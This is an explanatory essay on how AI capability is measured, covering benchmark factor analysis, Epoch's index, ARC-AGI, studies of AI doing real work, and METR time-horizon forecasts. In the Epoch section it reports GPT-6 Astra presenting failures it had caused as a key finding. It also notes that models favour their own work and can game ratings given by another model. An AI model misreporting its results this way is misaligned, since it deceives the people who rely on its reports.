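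The general factor may be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from late 2024 onward. We would expect such a drop if developers had begun to specialise, but the second group contained only four models, so the evidence is very weak.

### What a common factor shows

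A strong general factor makes it reasonable to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. It also counts against the idea that developers inflate each score separately. If one company had trained heavily for the mathematics test and another for the law test, the scores would not line up so well. (They could still line up if the same companies trained heavily for everything.)

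The correlation between models' scores on different tests is weak evidence that models have a single underlying ability. If we compared a thousand schools by the quality of their libraries, laboratories and swimming pools, all three would correlate because rich schools can afford better versions of everything. No shared mechanism connects a library to a swimming pool. Training budgets could produce the same pattern in AI. A model with ten times the computing power and data might get better at law and at chemistry even if it learned them separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* adds that later models tend to beat earlier ones at everything, which pushes up the correlations, and that models learn from overlapping text.

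Psychologists have the same argument about people. Some think g, the general factor inferred from correlations between people's scores on different mental tests, is a real property of the brain, while others think it only summarises many overlapping abilities.

Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that all models share, because it works on differences between models. Suppose a hundred models take ten tests. Their scores on nine of them rise and fall together perfectly, and every model scores zero on the tenth. One factor would then explain all the variation in scores, even though every model failed the tenth test.

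A general factor also doesn't show that models resemble people. None of these datasets includes human test-takers, and even a group of very weak models could have a strong general factor, because correlations don't measure the level of ability. Ilić and Gignac therefore call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or just achievement, meaning skill acquired through training.

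### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. This is useful if one number can capture most of the differences between models.

A simple average wouldn't work, because different models take different tests. A model with 90% on an easy test may be worse than one with 40% on a hard test. Epoch instead uses a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers:

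expected score = S(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The number a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and gives 50% when C equals D. A computer then fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once.

For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1. The expected score is 50% for a model with a capability of 150, 73% for one at 160, and 88% for one at 170. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

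Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, it reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 on this index means that it is further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the abilities that benchmarks test. Forecasters use the index to judge how fast AI is improving. But no point on the scale represents a human, so the index can't show how close a model is to AGI unless someone works out where people would score.

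### Scoring AI against a list of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, a well-established theory of human mental abilities, to define ten domains. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means matching a well-educated adult in all ten.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
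| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, so their total scores are mainly of historical interest. The breakdown is more useful because it shows weaknesses the models share, which a general factor does not show. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something in one conversation and still know it in the next.

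The total also depends on the choice to add up points, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. If all domains count equally, a system that scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth gets the same total as one that scores 82% in all ten.

| Way of combining the scores | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | Ten at 82% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add, then divide by ten) | 82% | 82% |
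| Geometric mean (multiply, then take the tenth root) | 72% | 82% |
| Harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of 1/score) | 50% | 82% |
| Minimum | 10% | 82% |

Which of these is right depends on how real tasks use the domains. If every task used just one domain, picked at random, both systems would succeed 82% of the time and the arithmetic mean would be correct. If every task needed all ten, and each score was an independent chance of success, the chances would multiply. The even system would then succeed about 14% of the time and the uneven one about 4%, so even the minimum would overstate how often the uneven system succeeds.

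Most real tasks fall somewhere in between. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, deals with this by averaging over many kinds of mean. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, and the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M(p) over p from −1 to 1. The uneven system in the example gets about 70% on this measure. GPT-5 gets only 24%, less than half its arithmetic score, mostly because of its zero for long-term memory.

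Penalising unevenness makes sense for an AI that has to replace a person, since one serious weakness can make it fail at the whole job. But as a definition of general intelligence, it can be too strict. Someone blind from birth would score close to zero on visual processing, so the harmonic mean and minimum of their scores would also be close to zero, yet it would be absurd to conclude that they have almost no general intelligence. The result also depends on how researchers divide up the domains. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated long-term memory as one domain instead of two, GPT-5 would not have scored zero in any domain.

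A single score also leaves out how hard the failed tasks were. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. The paper argues that testers should measure how broadly and reliably a system performs at each level of difficulty, and stop assuming that a hidden quality called intelligence lies behind the scores.

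### ARC-AGI and the test of new tasks

Most benchmarks don't test how well a system handles tasks that nobody prepared it for. Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are the best-known attempt to test this. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In the first version, from 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. The best result in the foundation's competition rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). The second version, from 2025, uses harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two people had solved each one within two attempts. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

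Both versions now leave little room to measure further progress. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, scored 91.25% on the second version.

Faisal also mentions a model with just 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that scored 35.69% on the second version's public leaderboard. That is tiny compared with modern language models. If such a small system can solve about a third of the puzzles, a fair score on them doesn't require general intelligence.

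The third version, released in March 2026, is a set of simple video games with no instructions. Players have to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. *Schema* (2026) reports that ARC Prize published 25 games and kept another 110 back for testing.

ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best human result, which was harder to match. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) therefore warns that early scores aren't directly comparable with later ones.

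The scoring heavily penalizes extra actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI 100, which earns the AI a score of (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. A very low score can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it is finishing levels very inefficiently.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
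|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays to see what went wrong. The models often noticed correctly what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. They also dropped correct ideas and kept wrong ones.

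Some of the improvement since then comes from the setup. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each action. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that scores tripled when one setting kept the model's earlier reasoning and another condensed it when it got too long. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used standard conditions to keep comparisons fair. It now publishes results for both setups.

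The setup that keeps the model's reasoning between moves seems closer to the human test, since the human players could remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize also has a point that a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone. Either way, the best score rose from below 1% to above 80% in about six months.

When its reasoning was kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. But the model cost much more than human players did. Its best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 a game if it played each of the 55 test games once, while human players cost about $13 a game plus a small bonus.

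These results weaken the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that current systems can't cope with novelty, because the models learned new games from less experience than people needed. But the games were of a familiar type, and developers had 25 public examples to practise on, so heavy practice could still explain part of the result.

Skill at one kind of new task doesn't guarantee skill at another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the second version of ARC-AGI, 83.9% and 81.7% respectively, but on the third version they score 72.44% and 2.55%. Different setups might explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it.

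ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress and does not claim that the model is AGI. It said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and much of what people do has neither. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

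## How well do high test scores carry over to real work?

The most direct way to learn how well AI does at work is to give it tasks from real jobs and have professionals judge the results. Such studies are slow and expensive, so there are few of them and most are small. They generally find that models do much worse at work than you would expect from their test scores, but that the models are improving fast.

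### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, tests models on its own staff's work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his job to AI agents. They failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded each piece of work against a rubric listing what it would require from an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand that task over to AI.

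The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, a poor result for models that had few benchmarks left to beat. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that its model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

Hong and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the easier rubric items first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to automating the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 crammed far too much into one graph despite seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this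 work if a person had submitted it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November round with newer models. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for letting models check their own work.

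One reason two models can tie on the index and differ by 17 points at work is that a single number can hide different strengths. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Anyone choosing a model to write code would care about the software engineering score. Chance may also explain part of the 17-point gap, since one or two unusual tasks can move an average over so few tasks.

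The finding that no model met the standard on any task understates what AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered and keeps those they can't yet do. For example, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step. Two Claude models also matched the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre, which is useful even if it falls short of what Epoch expects from its staff.

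### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data than Epoch, because its researchers delegate work to coding agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, examines how often those agents succeed. The report sorts tasks by how long a person would probably need for them and estimates the share that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

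| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rate doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. But it varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

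This large difference makes the averages harder to interpret. If half of all delegated tasks are monitoring and half are inference code, the success rates above give an average of 52%. If researchers then delegate more monitoring, so that it makes up 70% of tasks, the average rises to 63% even though the agents have not improved. Researchers who come to trust their agents may instead give them harder work, and the average would then understate the agents' progress.

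The company is also evaluating its own product. The Rundown AI pointed out that the company's earlier report, from September, left uncertain outcomes out of the success charts. If most of those outcomes were failures, the actual success rates were lower than the charts showed. The report also counted tasks as successful when people had stepped in to help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

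An agent that finishes a task alone can still be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. Still, these are real tasks that somebody wanted done, at a company that should know how to use its own models. They are therefore better evidence than any benchmark could provide that agents now finish many half-day research tasks unaided, even if the exact percentages are doubtful.

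### Freelance projects and office documents

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can do paid freelance work from start to finish. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work (Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the design). Projects average about 25 hours and $600 each.

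People compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional made. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge that a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 16.1% |

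Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports the rise from 2.5% to 16.1%, or from about six projects to about 39. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a slightly lower figure for Fable 5, 15.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July, so today's best rate is probably higher.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives a very different impression. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, spreadsheet or nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All three models are now several releases old.

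GPT-5.4 equalled or beat professionals 83% of the time on GDPval, a test of paid work, while the slightly newer GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on a test of freelance projects. Both results can be right because the tests cover different work. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, comes with all the files it needs, and usually ends in some kind of document, which language models are good at producing. A freelance project takes more than three times as long and may require a 3D model or an edited video. A headline that AI "matches professionals" therefore means very little unless it specifies the work.

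Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both benchmarks and expect AI to become more useful in practice as its scores improve. But the tasks, even the freelance projects, are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs, so a high score would not show that AI can replace the professional. A freelancer also has to find the client, work out what the client wants and respond when the client changes their mind.

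### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

Automatic scoring can explain part of the gap between test scores and real work, even when the tasks are realistic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects (*Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, 2025). The model's code passed the automatic tests in 38% of attempts. METR's reviewers read a sample of the code as a project's own maintainers would, and found none that the project could have accepted without changes.

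The code that passed usually did what the task required, but it had too few tests of its own, poor documentation, or a style that would have made it hard for others to maintain. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix it, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. So a model whose code never meets a maintainer's standard could still save a developer a lot of work.

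METR repeated the exercise in 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark in which models fix reported faults in real software. Maintainers of some of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed the benchmark's tests, written by models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and would have rejected about half. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected some human code that the projects had accepted. Without the adjustment, the rejection rate would have been higher.

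Newer models may write tidier code, so the exact fractions may no longer hold. But the automatic tests used for scoring still check only the properties that somebody thought of and could express in code.

### Models that do well alone and badly with people

Many jobs require working with someone who doesn't know which facts matter. A medical trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, shows how much difference this can make. In the trial, 1,298 adults in Britain read descriptions of medical situations. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used their normal methods, such as a search engine.

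When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them.

The transcripts show that users often left out important symptoms, as real patients do, and the models didn't always ask about them. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and users had trouble telling which to believe. Two users described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

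The trial used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. Today's models are better at asking questions, and the participants were imagining an illness instead of suffering from one, so the trial is better evidence about testing than about whether current chatbots give useful medical advice. Bean and colleagues also ran the test with patients simulated by a language model, and these did better than the human participants. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how useful the product was.

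### How small errors add up

A benchmark question often needs one answer, but a project can need dozens of steps, each relying on the earlier ones. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent has only a 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, chance of finishing the project without an error.

Repair changes this a great deal. If e is the chance of an error at each step, r is the share of errors that the agent notices and fixes, and n is the number of steps, then

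chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

With e at 3%, this gives:

| Share of errors fixed | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 5% |
| Half | 74% | 22% |
| Nine in ten | 94% | 74% |

An agent that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes does better on a 100-step project than an agent that fixes none of them does on a 20-step project. A modest improvement at noticing mistakes could therefore cause a sudden jump in how much work an agent can do alone, while barely changing its scores on short questions.

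But an agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it. In programming that is often easy, because a broken program crashes or fails a test within seconds. GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment for Epoch ran without crashing and produced plausible numbers, which the model wrote up. Developers sometimes add a second agent as a critic. The Decoder describes such a setup on the Remote Labor Index, where the critic prompts the first agent to revise its work. This should help most when the critic can see things that the first agent missed, which is least likely when both have the same poor judgment about graphics.

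The assumption that errors are independent is also wrong. An agent that misunderstands the assignment at the first step will get most of the later steps wrong too, but it may make no errors on an assignment that suits it. OpenAI's figures provide a rough check. Tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band are about twice as long as those in the two-to-four-hour band. If errors occurred at a constant rate and were never repaired, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply about 0.46², or 21%, on the longer ones. OpenAI measured 35%. For the March figures, the same calculation predicts 5%, and the measured rate was 13%.

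Agents therefore succeed at longer tasks more often than the simple calculation implies. Repairing errors along the way could be the reason, or success could depend more on the type of task than on its length. Researchers may also delegate a long task only when they think it suits an agent. These explanations matter when using a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, to forecast what it will do next.

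### Unclear goals and missing context

Some work goes wrong from the start because the worker doesn't know what the client wants or where to find the relevant facts. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, but a manager's email might say only "can you sort out the Henderson thing before Thursday". A colleague of two years would know what to do, even though the email leaves out almost all the necessary information.

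The testing firm Artificial Analysis built a benchmark, AA-Briefcase, from projects that each represent several weeks of office work. The information a model needs is scattered over thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

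The 3% figure is so low partly because work has to meet every criterion to pass. A model that met each of 20 independent criteria 84% of the time would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks. Whether work that misses a few criteria is a near miss or a failure depends on the client, since three flaws are a problem in a tax return but still leave a slide deck useful as a draft.

OpenAI also tested how missing context affects performance on GDPval. GPT-5 did worse when it was given shorter instructions and had to work out more for itself. People would presumably do worse too, but unlike most models, they can ask a colleague for the missing information.

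### Why ability is so uneven

In 2023, an experiment with management consultants popularised the word "jagged" to describe how models are much better at some tasks than at others. The most common explanation is that training works best where answers are easy to check. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Mathematics and programming both allow almost unlimited practice of this kind.

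It is hard to train a model to write good business strategies because nobody will know for years whether a strategy worked, and even then the outcome depends on luck and on what competitors did. Developers can pay experts to rate the model's proposals, but experts are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They can use another model to rate the proposals, but then the first model may learn to write proposals that get high ratings without being good strategies.

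Research judgement shows the difficulty. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of the 92 pairs, where coin flips would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. Fable 5 is a superb mathematician by most people's standards, but on this task it was closer to guessing than to an expert. (The test assumes that the experts are right, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also lose marks.)

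Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, however. Inference code is fairly easy to test, because you can run it and check the output, yet it was among the worst categories in OpenAI's report. One possible reason is that such code has to fit into a huge internal system and stay fast under heavy use, which a short practice problem can't reproduce.

A second cause is that models learn little on the job. A model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. It can read notes from earlier work, but reading about a skill is a poor substitute for practising it. A new employee who gets the first three charts wrong will probably have learned the house style by the thirtieth, whereas a model starts its thirtieth chart with the same abilities as its first, plus whatever notes fit into its working memory. An exam taken before people are hired doesn't measure how they will improve at work,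 which is much of what makes them worth employing.

### Will the unevenness last?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) that AI's uneven ability may last a long time. She argues that some tasks will always be easier to check than others, and that some depend on context that is hard to give to a machine. Many people instead see the unevenness as a passing phase, after which AI will overtake people at everything more or less at once. If Toner is right, AI may remain superhuman at some things and unreliable at others for years, while people fill in the weak spots.

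The opposing argument is that the weak spots keep disappearing. Critics used to point to mistakes in basic arithmetic, invented facts and miscounted letters. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, still sees important weaknesses in Claude Fable 5.2, but writes that they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. The best freelance score rose more than sixfold in nine months. If the two Epoch rounds are comparable, the best score on its staff's work rose from 65% to 82% in about a month.

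The most striking evidence for this side concerns choosing experiments, a kind of judgement that people expected to stay human for longer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models do this on eight AI research problems, such as selecting good training data, each with a budget of 40 hours on one powerful chip. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Because the coding agent is always the same, the test separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming.

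Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline. They then compared how much computing time people and models needed to reach the same result. A model that needs 20 hours when the expert needs 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

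This is a strong result, since the experts had worked at places like Google DeepMind and OpenAI and the comparison used the best expert on each problem. But the quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models were also less careful about random variation than the strongest experts, who measured it first and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

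Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that were quick and easy to score, which also favours machines. To see how much this mattered, they hid the scoring rule on four of the eight problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the rule in view. Even so, a drop of about half is what we would expect if Toner's argument is right.

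TasteVal gave everyone the problem to solve, but choosing a problem seems to be harder for AI. In a test on political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to come up with better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. A proposal can differ from what people published and still be excellent, so this comparison measures how conventional the models' ideas are as well as how good they are.

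Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found none with a truly new component. This lack of originality may be a weak objection, though, because the experts didn't invent anything either. Only 8% of the experts' submissions changed the structure of an existing method, and most combined known parts.

Toner and the people who expect the weak spots to disappear could both be right, because an AI's abilities can stay uneven after the weak spots are gone. Suppose an average professional scores 100 at every task, and an AI scores 300 at mathematics and 60 at managing a project. If both of the AI's scores double, to 600 and 120, the gap between them will grow from 240 to 480, but the AI will no longer be worse than the professional at either task. How soon AI can replace people at whole jobs depends on how soon its lowest scores pass 100, and those scores are in the work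 that researchers find hardest to measure.

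## How do forecasters get from test scores to a date?

Most forecasts of human-level AI extend a trend. A forecaster picks something measurable, such as the length of the tasks AI can finish, works out how fast it is growing, and decides what level would count as human-level. The choice of level can move the date as much as the growth rate can, though the growth rate gets most of the attention.

### METR's time horizon

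The best-known trend comes from METR, the nonprofit that had software maintainers review AI-written code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

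To time the tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating, and then gives the model six tries at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a curve for the chance of success:

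P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is 0 and the model's chance of success is 50%. Because the logarithm counts doublings, the curve treats the step from 10 to 20 minutes as the same size as the step from 10 to 20 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, makes a convenient example because both of its horizons are public. It had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers fix the curve. It takes 2.45 halvings to get from 137 minutes down to 25, and a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β is ln(4)/2.45, or about 0.56. The rest follows:

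| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The fit is unreliable for the top two rows. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could skew the result. The 95% figure has much the same problem. If a model fails 6% of even the easiest tasks because it misreads instructions, it has no 95% horizon, but the formula will still produce one.

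The 50% figure is also easy to misread. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works alone for two hours, since it usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would. One of the metric's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that people often get this wrong and treat the measurements as more precise than they are.

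### From doubling times to dates

The best models' horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR summarises the trend as a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

To turn this into a date, start with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. METR first put it at about 14.5 hours, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes. METR then found that it had been fitting the curve with an extra penalty term by mistake, as METR (2026) explains, and corrected its figures in March. The waiting time is

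doubling time × log₂(target length / 12 hours)

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings away. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings away.

| Trend used | Doubling time | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

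All of these dates are for 50% success on the sort of task METR uses. For one-year tasks, the choice of trend alone moves the date by more than two years.

Which trend to use depends on why progress sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, attributes the fast growth largely to companies rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning. Companies can't keep multiplying that amount once it is a large share of their total computing power, so the post predicts a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027. This argument is sensible, but forecasts based on the slower trend have been too low before. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, and Cotra wrote a follow-up titled *I underestimated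 AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

The starting point is uncertain too. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

Two reanalyses have looked for problems in METR's method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats the human times as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting the failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the timings could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as expected if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, the doubling time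 would be wrong too.

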